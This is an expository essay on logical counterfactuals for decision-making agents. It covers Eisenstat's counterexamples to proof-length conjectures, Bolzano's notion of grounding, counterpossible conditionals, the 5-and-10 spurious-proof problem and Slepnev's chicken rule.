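Sam Eisenstat did refute it, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a simplified version of his argument. A program A chooses between two actions, and a program U computes the payoff:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if PA is consistent, return 10
        otherwise, return 0
    otherwise, return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10", return 1
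    otherwise, return 2
```

As with FairBot, nobody could run these exactly as written. Since PA is consistent, action 1 seems to be worth 10 and action 2 is worth 5, yet PA proves that action 1 yields 0.

To see why, let T be PA with one extra assumption, "A() = 1 and U() is not 0". Someone reasoning in T can argue as follows:

1. A took action 1 and the payoff is not 0, so by U's code PA is consistent.
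2. A takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10".
3. PA can verify that this proof exists, and A's code turns such a proof into action 1. So PA also proves A() = 1, and therefore U() = 10.
4. If PA proved "A() = 1 implies U() = 0" as well, it would prove that U() is both 0 and 10. PA is consistent, so it does not prove this.
5. If a theory does not prove "P implies Q", adding "P and not Q" to it does not create a contradiction. So PA remains consistent with the addition of "A() = 1 and U() is not 0". But PA with that addition is T.

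T therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which applies to T as well as PA, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so T is inconsistent. PA thus refutes the extra assumption, which means it proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 0".

PA does not prove the opposite conditional, "A() = 1 implies U() is not 0". If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so A's search would succeed and A would take action 1, for a payoff of 0. PA cannot rule this out, because it cannot prove its own consistency. For the same reason, PA does not prove that action 1 yields 10, so A's search fails and A takes action 2, which yields 5.

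One conditional has a proof and the other has none, so the conjecture's condition holds on any reading of "much shorter". The conjecture therefore implies that A would have got 0 by taking action 1. By the same argument, it implies that PA would have been inconsistent if A had taken action 1, but no program's choice can make arithmetic inconsistent. Eisenstat allows that someone might be unsure whether action 1 would have yielded 0 or 10, but an account of counterfactuals should not make the less plausible answer certain.

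Eisenstat also gives a version in which both statements have proofs, which answers the possible objection that comparing a proof with no proof at all is a special case. In this version, A stops its search at proofs of length n. PA's proof that action 1 yields 0 still works, and its length grows only in proportion to log n, roughly because the proof must include the number n but not the steps of the search. PA now also proves that action 1 yields 10, by running A, finding that it takes action 2, and applying explosion. That proof must be longer than n, because A would have found a shorter one and taken action 1. If n is a billion, log n is about 30, so the first proof is far shorter even with a large constant factor.

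The conjecture also fails when the payoffs don't explicitly mention the consistency of PA. In an example from Benja Fallenstein, action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 0 if PA proves that the agent will not take it, and 10 otherwise. The agent searches for proofs about payoffs and follows the chicken rule, which makes it immediately take any action it proves it will not take. PA proves that action 1 yields 0, so the agent takes action 2 and gets only 5.

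Eisenstat argues that his proof departs from the meaning of "if A took action 1" at step 2, which infers from A's action that A's search succeeded, and so infers a cause from its effect. The inference is logically valid, and ordinary deduction has no causal arrows. But a designer who supposes an action by surgery cuts the arrows into that action, so the search still fails, PA is still consistent, and action 1 yields 10.

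One commenter defended the proof's conclusion by suggesting that the agent might reason that choosing action 1 of its own free will would make PA inconsistent, though the commenter mostly didn't believe this. Eisenstat considered, with doubts, whether a payoff of 0 might be right relative to PA's limited knowledge.

### The revived conjecture

Garrabrant chose not to name a proof system, which leaves room to avoid the problem. If "PA is consistent" is added as an axiom, the proof that action 1 pays 10 takes only a few lines, since it only requires checking U's code. The proof that action 1 pays 0 still needs Gödel's theorem. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposes a new conjecture based on this difference.

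Let S be a set of axioms that includes the supposition, and let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, or infinity if there is none. The value of φ given S is

ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ)).

If S proves φ and does not prove its negation, the value is 1. The formula is more useful when S is inconsistent, for example because it contains a false supposition about a program's output and enough axioms to refute it. S then proves both φ and its negation, and the value is close to 1 if the proof of φ is much shorter than the proof of its negation.

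Suppose that S consists of PA, "PA is consistent" and A() = 1. Suppose also, with invented lengths, that the direct proof that U() = 10 takes 20 lines and the shortest proof that U() is not 10 takes 1,980. The value of U() = 10 is then 1,980/2,000, or 0.99, which is the answer Eisenstat's example seemed to call for. Without the consistency axiom, there is no proof that U() = 10, so the value is 0.

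Adding one consistency axiom might not be enough for other programs, so the revived conjecture uses a series of stronger theories. PA+1 is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 adds the consistency of PA+1, and so on. The conjecture applies to programs that refer to each other's behaviour only inside a □, like the FairBots. It is that, for large enough N, the correct payoff for an action is the one with a high value given PA+N and the supposition that the agent takes that action. Two different payoffs cannot both have values well above 2/3 if there is a short proof that they differ.

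The formula also accounts for some differences between impossible suppositions. If the shortest contradiction from S takes N lines, every value lies between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2). Supposing that 1 + 1 = 3 leads quickly to a contradiction. If it took 8 lines, every value would lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so nothing would be nearly certain under that supposition. Deriving a contradiction from the supposition that Fermat's Last Theorem is false presumably takes a very long proof, so a mathematician can reason about it with more confidence.

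But the values do not behave like probabilities. Suppose the shortest contradiction from S takes 600 lines, a proof of φ takes 300 and a proof of an unrelated sentence θ takes 200, so that a proof of both takes about 500. Then φ has value 600/900, or 0.67. "φ and θ" has value 600/1,100, or 0.55, and "φ and not θ" has a value of at least 200/800, or 0.25. These last two sentences cover every way for φ to be true, but their values add up to at least 0.8, not 0.67. An agent that multiplied payoffs by such values could rate a bet differently depending on how somebody split it into cases.

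### A digit of π

Eisenstat refuted the revival with an example that requires no unusual payoffs. The example is aimed at a strengthened version that also assumes PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. It works for any sentence that has no short proof or disproof, such as "this digit of π is even" for a distant digit. Given a length L, we choose a digit so far out that no proof shorter than L settles its parity, even with soundness as an axiom.

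```
U():
    if A() = 2, return 5
    if the digit is even, return 10
    otherwise, return 0

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10"
        in fewer than L symbols, return 1
    otherwise, return 2
```

A takes action 2. If PA had the short proof that A is looking for, A would take action 1 and get 10, and this would give a fairly short proof that the digit is even.

Suppose that A takes action 1. By A's code, PA has a short proof of "A() = 1 implies U() = 10". PA is sound, so the conditional is true, and U() = 10. This argument takes a few lines and doesn't use the digit's value. A similarly short proof that U() = 0 would give a short proof that the digit is odd, which presumably cannot exist. If the proof that U() = 10 took 15 lines and the proof that U() = 0 took a million, the value of U() = 10 would be above 0.9999.

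The result is the same if the digit is odd, in which case action 1 would really yield 0. As in Drescher's problem, a digit of π seems to depend on an agent's choice. Returning to the weaker axiom "PA is consistent" does not help here, because PA eventually proves the true value of U() and would be inconsistent if it also proved a false one. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* now includes a note that the revived conjecture also fails.

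One commenter at first accepted U() = 10 as a consequence of the supposition, but then noticed that the argument again runs backwards from an action to the mathematics that produced it. An obvious remedy is to replace A with the constant 1 wherever it appears in U and evaluate the result. This gives the right payoff in both of Eisenstat's examples, which is 10 when the payoff depends on PA's consistency and 10 or 0 when it depends on the digit.

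However, the replacement removes too much. Let B be a program with different code that also outputs 1 exactly when PA has the short proof that A looks for. If A had output 1, B presumably would have too. Inferring this requires reasoning back from A's output to the existence of the proof, then forward to B's output. The commenter kept the conjecture as the best available candidate for objective counterfactuals because linking related algorithms requires a little backward reasoning.

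This seems right about B, but the conjecture still fails. The inferences from A to B and from A to the digit are both short and begin with the same backward step, so proof length doesn't give a designer the reason they need to accept one and reject the other.

### What later proposals keep

*Counterfactual Induction* also uses proof lengths to determine what holds in an impossible world, but builds this idea into a logical inductor. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences by simulating a market where traders buy and sell shares that pay out if a sentence is true. The price of a share is the sentence's probability, and it becomes more accurate as the algorithm computes more.

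An ordinary logical inductor's probability of ψ given φ can be a poor guide to what would follow if φ were true. The inductor can learn that a whole class of sentences is false long before it disproves each member. If φ is in such a class, its probability is tiny, so traders can distort the conditional probability with very little money, and the known theorems about logical inductors offer little protection. *Counterfactual Induction* adds that people do not seem to reason by conditioning. To judge how a shortage of Estonian lumber would affect pencil prices, they imagine the shortage directly rather than dividing one probability by another.

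The proposal limits a sentence's value according to how short a proof of a contradiction it allows. Let S be the supposed statements, and suppose the shortest proof of a contradiction from S takes 1,000 lines. If adding φ reduces this to 50, φ fits badly with S, and its value should be at most about 50/1,000, or 0.05. The ratio can only be an upper limit, because when φ is unrelated to S, adding either φ or its negation leaves the shortest proof at 1,000 lines, and the two ratios add up to 2. So the proposal also requires that the values of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, that sentences which can be shown equivalent by simple propositional logic have the same value, and that the value of "φ or ψ" is at most the sum of the values of φ and ψ.

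Values that satisfy these rules need not form a probability distribution. Suppose exactly one of four events happens, and every group of one, two or three of them has a value of about 1/2. If the market's prices were probabilities, a trader could buy one share in each event for a total of 1 and hold shares whose values total about 2. So the prices have to follow looser rules. The post does not fully settle whether values that meet all the requirements always exist, because its author had trouble with the rule about "φ or ψ".

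*Counterfactual Induction* does not seem to avoid the problem with π. Given soundness and A() = 1, a few lines prove U() = 10, so adding U() = 0 leads to a contradiction almost immediately and gets a very low value. It also does not supply an order. When a commenter asked what happens if each of two sentences implies the other, the reply was that each should have a high value given the other if those proofs are short and both sentences are hard to refute, so two programs that prove things about each other would still form a circle.

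In Donald Hobson's proposition graphs, proof length is a distance. Each sentence is a node, and a line joins two sentences if one allowed substitution turns one into the other, such as replacing "not-p and not-q" with "not (p or q)". A proof is a walk from a trivially true sentence to the theorem. The lines have no direction because equivalence is symmetric.

A later proposal tried to perform surgery on such a graph. Deleting the node for a single sentence doesn't help, because the walk can go through the sentence's double negation. The designer has to cut a set of sentences that every proof of the target passes through and put the supposition in their place. This is the kind of operation that Eisenstat found missing from logic, but many different cuts would work, and the proposal gives no rule for choosing among them.

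### How far proof length depends on the formal system

These difficulties would remain even if proof length were perfectly objective. It also depends on several choices that somebody has to make.

The length of a proof depends on what is counted and on the rules of deduction. Pudlák (1998) explains in *The Lengths of Proofs* that a proof with few lines may contain enormous formulas, so counting lines and counting symbols can give very different results. The most common deduction systems are polynomially equivalent, meaning that a proof in one can be translated into another with at most polynomial growth in size, for example from n to n² but not to 2ⁿ. This equivalence does not extend to systems without the cut rule, which lets a proof establish a lemma and then use it. Removing cuts can lengthen a proof by more than any fixed number of repeated exponentials.

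A designer could ignore cut-free systems and count only differences in proof length too large for a polynomial to remove. Eisenstat's bounded example passes this test, since n is exponential in log n. But the test only makes sense for an infinite family of problems, because for any single pair of sentences, some polynomial is large enough to cover the difference. Garrabrant wanted his conjecture to apply to single pairs. His "half as long" criterion does, but switching between two ordinary proof systems could reverse the result.

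The axioms matter even when they lead to exactly the same theorems. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (Pakhomov and Daoud, 2026) compares two axiomatizations of Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication. One uses induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then every number has it. The other replaces induction with a separate axiom for each prime p, stating that every number leaves a remainder between 0 and p − 1 on division by p.

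For each n, Presburger arithmetic has a sentence amounting to the claim that every number can be divided, with a remainder, by every positive number up to 2^(2ⁿ). With induction, the length of the proof grows only polynomially in n. Without induction, any proof must use an axiom for some prime close to that limit, and writing the axiom down takes more than 2^(2ⁿ − 1) symbols, which is over two billion for n = 5. Two agents could therefore accept the same truths of Presburger arithmetic and still disagree about which of them come first.

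*Counterfactual Induction* notes that a sentence's value can also depend on its wording, because the proof that two versions are equivalent has a length of its own. The post has to require equal values for equivalent versions, since proof lengths alone do not guarantee them.

The order also changes as mathematics develops. Once a theorem is proved, people commonly use it without proving it again. A commenter on the revived conjecture noted that the contradiction in Eisenstat's first example is much easier to find if Gödel's theorem is already among the axioms. In the invented figures above, adding the theorem as an axiom might cut the proof that U() is not 10 from 1,980 lines to 30. The value of U() = 10 would then fall from 0.99 to 0.6, although nobody has learned anything new about the program.

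Moving to a stronger theory can change proof lengths even more. Consider the sentence "PA has no proof of this sentence shorter than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If PA had a shorter proof, it could also verify that the proof exists, which would refute the sentence and make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the sentence is true. PA can prove it by checking every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols, but that proof is itself at least a googolplex symbols long. If "PA is consistent" is added as an axiom, the argument above becomes a short proof.

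Gödel stated a general result of this kind, now known as the speed-up theorem, in 1936. First-order arithmetic makes general claims about numbers, second-order arithmetic also makes them about sets of numbers, and so on. According to Buss's *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, each level can shorten proofs from the level below by more than any computable function can describe. Gödel never gave a proof, but other logicians proved the version that measures proof length in symbols. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of the version that measures length in steps, for arithmetic with ordinary addition and multiplication.

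The effect also occurs with sentences that don't refer to themselves. Harvey Friedman found a statement about sequences of branching diagrams that has a short proof in second-order arithmetic, but whose shortest proof in PA is longer than a tower of exponents a thousand levels high. A fact can therefore come extremely late in PA's proof order and early in a stronger theory's.

### Relative to a system but not to an agent

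Someone could accept all this and still hold that the order is relative only to a formal system. Once the axioms, rules and measure of length are fixed, the shortest proofs have definite lengths, no matter who is reasoning. This position is coherent, and it would give agents a shared standard if they all adopted the same system.

It is harder to say which system they should adopt. If each agent uses the system it reasons in, the order is relative to the agent after all. Choosing PA for everyone gives the wrong answer in Eisenstat's first example, and correcting it requires the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove. The revived conjecture would avoid the choice by using ever stronger theories, provided the answer eventually stops changing. In the example with π, however, adding soundness makes the wrong answer easy to prove. Hobson hoped to weight all equivalent versions of a theory by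 simplicity, which would make the choice less arbitrary, but somebody would still have to choose a measure of simplicity.

An agent that has to act also needs to find the shortest proofs. In general it knows only the shortest ones it has found so far, and those depend on where it has looked. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* gives the example of naive set theory, whose axioms lead quickly to a contradiction. Before Bertrand Russell discovered it, mathematicians had drawn mostly sensible conclusions from those axioms, even though a short proof of the contradiction existed all along. A commenter concluded that counterfactuals seem to be "mind-dependent" in practice, and suggested measuring distance by a particular search procedure instead, which would replace proof order with learning order.

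The revived conjecture covers only "third person" counterfactuals, which an outside observer uses to judge an agent. An observer with plenty of time and an agreed formal system can use proof length consistently. But Eisenstat's examples show that the observer can still get the wrong answer, because a short proof may run from an action back to its causes. The middle position is therefore stable as a convention for ordering sentences, but it needs a further explanation of why later facts in that order depend on earlier ones.

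## Dependence among mathematical truths apart from proof

Yudkowsky considered a complete graph of which mathematical facts make which others true, and Drescher asked what its arrows would mean. The arrows cannot stand for short proofs, because a short proof can run from an action back to its causes. Bernard Bolzano, a logician from Prague, gave an older answer. His *Theory of Science* (1837) describes an order among truths that does not depend on the length of their proofs or on how anyone discovers them.

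### The ground of a truth

Bolzano built on Aristotle's distinction between a proof that something is so and a proof that gives the reason why. In *On Bolzano's Alleged Explicativism*, Dubucs and Lapointe credit Bolzano as the first to distinguish explicitly between deductions that make people certain of a truth and deductions that give its objective ground. Philosophers now call the relation between ground and consequence "grounding".

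One of his examples is the truth that Socrates was an Athenian and a philosopher. Its ground consists of two simpler truths, that Socrates was an Athenian and that he was a philosopher. Someone who reads the combined statement in a reliable book can deduce from it that Socrates was a philosopher, and may have no other reason to believe it. But being both an Athenian and a philosopher is not why Socrates was a philosopher. The combined truth and the two simpler ones can be deduced from each other, but only the simpler ones ground the combined one. This is the difference that a designer could not get from implication or equivalence.

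Bolzano could not define grounding and suspected that it was too simple to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bolzano's Logic* explains that he described it through a list of claims instead. Grounding holds only between truths, no truth grounds itself, and two truths never ground each other. Some truths have no ground, such as the truth that there is something. These basic truths need not be obvious, and people may need a proof before they accept one, so the order of grounds can differ from the order in which anyone learns them. Bolzano also thought that "A causes B" means that A's existence partly grounds B's. If so, one graph could include both causes and logical facts, as functional decision theory requires.

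His ban on mutual grounding excludes circles of two truths but not of three, because it covers only immediate grounds, and he held that the ground of a ground is a more remote kind of support. He argued separately that the grounds of a purely mathematical truth always trace back to basic truths in finitely many steps, which excludes circles of any size. Present-day accounts usually exclude all circles by making grounding transitive, since any circle would then make a truth ground itself, which they forbid. These accounts treat asymmetry as a requirement on what counts as grounding, so if two facts seem to ground each other, at least one appearance must be mistaken, though we cannot tell which from the requirement alone.

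The two FairBots show how this can remove a circle. The first cooperates because PA proves that the second does, and the second cooperates because PA proves that the first does. But a proof exists because of PA's axioms and rules, not because its conclusion is true. Each program's cooperation is therefore grounded in a fact about proofs, not in the other's cooperation. Removing the circle also removes the link between the programs, so agents that chose by surgery on this graph would lose their reason to cooperate.

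### Two copies and a shortened predictor

Suppose program A runs on two machines with the same input and outputs 1. Each machine displays 1 because A outputs 1 on that input and because the machine runs A correctly. Neither display grounds the other. Grounding therefore supports the graph Yudkowsky drew for his two calculators, which has one node for the computation and an arrow from it to each machine.

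Suppose that a predictor runs S, a version of A without the parts that provably never affect the output. Given the theorem that A and S always agree, one can deduce either program's output from the other's. But Bolzano conjectured that a purely mathematical truth is never simpler than the truths that ground it. On this view, the theorem is too complex to help ground either output, because it involves both programs while a statement of either output involves only one. So neither output grounds the other through the theorem. The two outputs plausibly have a common ground in the steps that S keeps.

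This matters in Newcomb's problem. If A sets its own output by surgery, it cuts the arrow from the shared steps to that output, so the forecast stays fixed and A takes both boxes. If A instead sets the result of the shared steps, the forecast changes too, and A takes one box. Grounding determines the arrows but not which node a decision sets. Yudkowsky's merging of programs that the agent can prove equivalent would determine the node, but it depends on what the agent can prove, and the objective order was supposed to avoid that dependence.

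The order is easy to compute within a single run, because each step uses the results of earlier ones. Comparing different programs is much harder. Bolzano's sufficient condition for grounding requires each premise to be the simplest of all the statements equivalent to it. If the input is the part that may vary, "A outputs 1" and "S outputs 1" are equivalent when they are true for the same inputs, and no algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs. His rule about complexity is also a problem, because a ten-line program can pass through states that take thousands of lines to write down, and the rule would prevent those states from grounding the program's output.

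Bolzano knew that his criteria could conflict. He sometimes wondered whether grounding was merely the ordering that lets people deduce the most truths from the fewest simple premises. This ordering would depend on the whole system of proofs rather than on comparing proofs pair by pair, but it would still require a measure of simplicity.

### Conditionals with impossible antecedents

Grounding relates only truths, so it cannot be used to determine what would follow from an output that A never gives. Philosophers call this the problem of counterpossibles, which are counterfactual conditionals with impossible antecedents. On the standard theory, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if P were true, Q would be true" holds when Q is true in the closest possible worlds where P is true. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the closest ones are those most similar to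 the actual world in the relevant respects. A has the same output in every possible world, so on this theory every conditional that supposes a different output is trivially true.

Rejecting this result requires giving up more than the restriction to possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* lists two minimal principles that the standard theory accepts: if P were true, P would be true; and if Q would be true, so would anything that follows logically from Q. Since a contradiction entails everything (the principle of explosion), the two together make every conditional with a contradictory antecedent true.

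Timothy Williamson accepts this conclusion. The trivial view keeps the theory of conditionals simple and preserves a neat link between counterfactuals and possibility. It could be correct about the English word "would" and still be useless to a decision procedure, which must avoid explosion.

*Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) defends the common-sense view that some counterpossibles are true and others false. Thomas Hobbes tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which is impossible. Yet "If Hobbes had succeeded, he would have turned into a werewolf" seems false. The theory in Nolan's *Impossible Worlds* (1997) adds impossible worlds to the possible ones, which allows the conditional to be false. On this theory, worlds where Hobbes succeeds and stays human are closer to ours than worlds where he succeeds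 and becomes a werewolf.

For the shortened predictor, the answer depends on which impossible world is closest. Suppose that A actually takes one box. In one world where it takes both, S also forecasts both, which preserves the general theorem that the programs agree. In another, S still forecasts one box, which preserves that particular output but makes the theorem fail. A one-boxer and a two-boxer could each call their preferred world closer without being wrong about the programs. The same choice arises for two copies, where a world may preserve the fact that both machines run the program correctly or preserve what the other machine displays.

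The worlds might also tie. Philosophers have long argued over what would be true if the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. Lewis held that neither "Bizet would be Italian" nor "Verdi would be French" is true. Stalnaker held that one of them is true but it is indeterminate which. Neither answer would give A a definite payoff to compare.

A ranking of worlds has one advantage over surgery because it can handle circular dependence. If S would change with A, and A would change with S, the closest worlds for both suppositions are the same, so the suppositions have the same consequences. The two outputs behave like a merged node, and nothing needs recomputing because each world is already complete. But the ranking must already contain all the information about dependence that the designer hoped to learn from it. A common rule places every possible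 world closer than every impossible one, but this doesn't help to choose among impossible worlds. *How Close Are Impossible Worlds* observes that few philosophers have worked out a detailed account of closeness, and argues that one of the few, by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, has a counterintuitive result.

### Knowledge or explanation

Defenders of the trivial view still need to explain why people accept some counterpossibles and reject others. One suggestion is that these judgements are epistemic and concern only what people know. On this reading, "If P equalled NP, encryption would fail" describes what people should expect if they learned that P equals NP. The conditional is useful while the question is open, but it does not describe a dependence among mathematical facts.

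*Mathematics and Explanatory Generality* (2019) similarly argues that mathematics helps to make scientific explanations general only by making physical dependencies easier for people to grasp. For computers, this might mean that a display depends on the wiring, and that the program is a convenient summary of how the wiring behaves. An arrow from the computation to the display would then reflect how people reason.

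The reply from mathematical explanation uses an example from Baron, Colyvan and Ripley's *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (2017). Some North American cicadas have life cycles of 13 or 17 years. A cicada with a 14-year cycle would coincide with predators whose cycles last 1, 2, 7 or 14 years. A 13-year cycle coincides only with cycles of 1 or 13 years, because 13 is prime. So if 13 also had the factors 2 and 6, these cicadas would not have 13-year cycles. But if its extra factors were 19 and 23, they still would, because the environment rules out predators with such long cycles. Everybody knows that 13 is prime, so ignorance about 13 cannot explain the difference between these conditionals.

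This is a serious difficulty for a simple epistemic reading, but it doesn't refute it, since someone could still say that the conditionals help us understand evolution. Baron and colleagues assume that the first conditional is true and the second false, then look for a procedure that gives those answers. They leave defending this assumption to others.

Evidence from English gives the explanatory reading limited support. *Counterfactuals and Abduction* (Cumming and Winans 2021) describes a woman who smells smoke and knows that her neighbours often barbecue. She can naturally say that they "must be" barbecuing, but not that they "will be" barbecuing now. Cumming and Winans argue that speakers don't naturally use "will" or "would" to state an explanation they have inferred from the fact it explains. They treat explanation as a relation in the world, although they think "will" and "would" mark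 the kind of evidence a speaker has.

This restriction would not repair proof order. The woman who smells smoke can say that her neighbours "will be drunk" because she reasons back to the barbecue and then forward to another of its effects. In Eisenstat's example with π, the restriction blocks the conclusion that, if A had output 1, the digit would have been even, because the digit would help explain that output. But it does not block the conclusion that the payoff would have been 10, which is reached by reasoning back to the digit and then forward to the payoff.

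### Supposing that 13 is composite

Baron and colleagues propose choosing which facts to hold fixed, then changing the fact in question and tracing the effects through everything else. To avoid contradiction, they first hold a large part of mathematics fixed, then hold less and less fixed until the contradictions disappear.

For the cicadas, Baron and colleagues replace multiplication with a function that differs only in making 2 times 6 equal 13. They keep the correspondence between numbers and years, so 13 years now divide into six periods of two years, and the 13-year cicadas meet more predators. But 6 + 6 is still 12, so multiplying a number by 2 is no longer always the same as adding it to itself. Baron and colleagues accept that contradictions may keep appearing further from the original change, and propose removing only those that bear on the question.

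Kasirzadeh (2021) argues in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations* that there is no clear way to escape these contradictions, and sometimes no robust way to trace the effects of the change. *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* objects that the altered numbers are no longer the natural numbers. By analogy, something with A's code and a different output might not be A. Baron and colleagues can answer that the speaker stipulates which number, or program, the supposition is about. That seems enough for a decision procedure, where it is known which program the supposition is about but not what else would change.

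What an agent concludes about its copy depends on which links it holds fixed. When Baron and colleagues imagine changing a number, they keep only the link between numbers and cicada life cycles. If they kept every link between numbers and the physical world, the change might alter the law of gravity and leave no galaxies for cicadas to live in. An agent in the twin's dilemma could likewise keep the program's link to both machines and cooperate, or keep only the link to its own machine and defect.

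The shortened predictor causes the same problem within mathematics. If A's output changes, the agent cannot keep both S's output and the theorem that the programs agree. When there are several ways to keep as much as possible, Baron and colleagues choose among them according to the evaluator's interests. But the agent wants to find out whether the forecast depends on its choice, and it cannot use that interest to pick the answer.

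An agent that keeps as many truths as possible may still give up unrelated ones. Suppose that A outputs 1 and that the trillionth digit of π is even. By explosion, "if A outputs 2, the digit is odd" is also true. When the agent supposes that A outputs 2, it must give up either this statement or the fact that the digit is even. It will keep the latter only if it already assumes that the digit does not depend on A's output.

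Baron and colleagues also draw a graph of the cicada case. In one test, they cut the arrows into the node for "13 and 17 share no factors with 2 or 3", set the node to false, and follow the arrows from it to the cicadas. Functional decision theory uses the same surgery, which works identically for mathematical and physical nodes. But Baron and colleagues supply the arrows themselves. Kasirzadeh reports that their later account of how one mathematical fact explains another holds "upstream mathematics" fixed. For instance, the product of three consecutive positive whole numbers is divisible by 6 because at least one of them is even and exactly one is divisible by 3. To suppose the fact about even numbers false while holding the facts upstream of it fixed, an agent must already know which facts those are.

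A direction of dependence is easier to defend when a mathematical fact explains a physical one. *The Narrow Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation* gives the example of Terry, who cannot untie a trefoil knot in his shoelace because no one can deform that knot into a plain loop. If the two shapes were equivalent, Terry would arguably have untied the lace. But it is arguably false that if he had untied the lace, the knot in it would have been a trefoil. This asymmetry supports arrows from a computation to the machines that run it, but it gives no direction between the outputs of two different programs.

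A designer can get computable answers by returning to a chosen proof system. Więckowski (2025), in *On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference*, replaces worlds with rules for reasoning from counterfactual assumptions. A reference proof system determines which statements count as facts, and the rules treat an assumption differently depending on whether it is factual, counterfactual or independent. Więckowski gives a decision procedure for these inferences, but to use it for A and S, a designer would have to write the connection between their outputs into the reference system.

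## Ordering by what the agent proves or learns first

An agent can use only what it has worked out by the time it acts. A designer could therefore let the agent's own sequence of discoveries determine its counterfactuals, instead of looking for an order that everyone shares. Whatever the agent has established when it decides stays fixed, and everything else may vary with its choice. The simplest agents of this kind search for proofs about payoffs and act on what they find. Their choices can depend on which proofs they find first, even when every proof is valid.

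### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant describe a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note, known as the 5-and-10 problem. The agent A wants only money, and it can read its own code and the code of U, the program that pays it:

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

A():
    spend a long time searching for PA proofs of
        "A() = 5 implies U() = x, and A() = 10 implies U() = y"
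        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof turns up with x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

If the search runs for long enough, it succeeds and the agent always takes the $5, even though $5 is less than $10. To see why, let P be the sentence "if A takes the $5 it gets $5, and if A takes the $10 it gets nothing".

1. Suppose PA proves P. The search then finds a proof with x greater than y, so A takes the $5.
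2. The first half of P is now true because U pays $5. The second half is true because A does not take the $10, and a false supposition implies anything.
3. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can follow this reasoning too, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P.
4. The search therefore finds a proof, and A takes the $5.

The proof of P is spurious. The agent refuses the $10 because it can prove that the $10 would be worth nothing, and it can prove this only because it refuses the $10. Thinking longer does not help, since the proof contains no mistake. A little doubt about the situation does not help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can still go wrong in the same way when it reasons about that case.

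This agent's code treats the two notes differently, because the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it does not. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof about the payoffs of both actions and takes the better action. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because a few lines of U's code are enough to show that each note is worth its face value.

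Checking short proofs first makes the learning order follow the proof order, but this protection is easy to lose. In a variation from *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, U returns 5 for action 1 and, after a long computation, 10 for action 2. An honest proof that action 2 returns 10 has to include the computation, while the spurious proof can skip it because it only needs to show that the agent never takes action 2. If the honest proof took a million lines and the spurious one 2,000, an agent that checked short proofs first would take action 1. If U instead returned 0 after the long computation, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the correct action, so a correct choice does not show that the reasoning was good.

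In the post's main example, another program, Q, searches for a proof instead of the agent, and the agent acts on the proof if it is valid. Q looks for a proof that action 1 is best. If Q finds one, the agent takes action 1, which makes the proof's conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. A designer therefore has to control which valid proofs reach the agent first, as well as ensure that proofs are checked for errors.

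Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, points out that these arguments work only if PA can prove both that a certain proof exists and that the agent would find it. For the notes, if PA proves both "the $10 yields nothing" and "the $10 yields $10", it must also prove that the agent would find the first proof before the second. If PA could complete the argument for both notes, it would prove both that the agent takes the $5 and that the agent takes the $10, a contradiction. An agent can therefore do worse if it knows its search order.

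### The chicken rule

Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) gives the standard remedy. UDT is updateless decision theory, which chooses the policy that looked best from an earlier state of knowledge. Slepnev's agent makes one choice and observes nothing beforehand, so here a policy is just an action. The agent also has an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether PA proves any given sentence. In Newcomb's problem, with A() = 1 for one box and A() = 2 for both, the programs are:

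```
U():
    small box = 1,000
    large box = 1,000,000 if A() = 1, otherwise 0
    if A() = 1, return large box
    otherwise, return small box + large box

A():
    if PA proves "A() is not a" for some action a, return a
    for each action a, find a value u such that
        PA proves "A() = a implies U() = u"
    return the action with the highest u
```

The first line of A is the chicken rule. Vladimir Nesov, who developed the approach with Slepnev, originally phrased it as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

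The agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. From U's code alone, PA proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and that taking both yields $1,000. Suppose PA also proved that taking one box yields $42. One action cannot have two payoffs, so PA would prove that the agent does not take one box. By the chicken rule, the agent would then take one box, and PA would have proved a falsehood. This cannot happen if PA proves only truths, so the agent finds only the correct payoffs.

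The rule blocks every proof in PA that the agent will not take some action, and any conditional that PA could prove only from such a proof. PA can still prove other links between computations. In the twin's dilemma, it can prove "if this program cooperates, so does its copy", which the agent needs in order to cooperate. Nesov pointed out that the rule also deals with the principle of explosion. PA does not refute "A() = a" for any action a, so adding that sentence to PA always gives a consistent theory of what would follow from the action.

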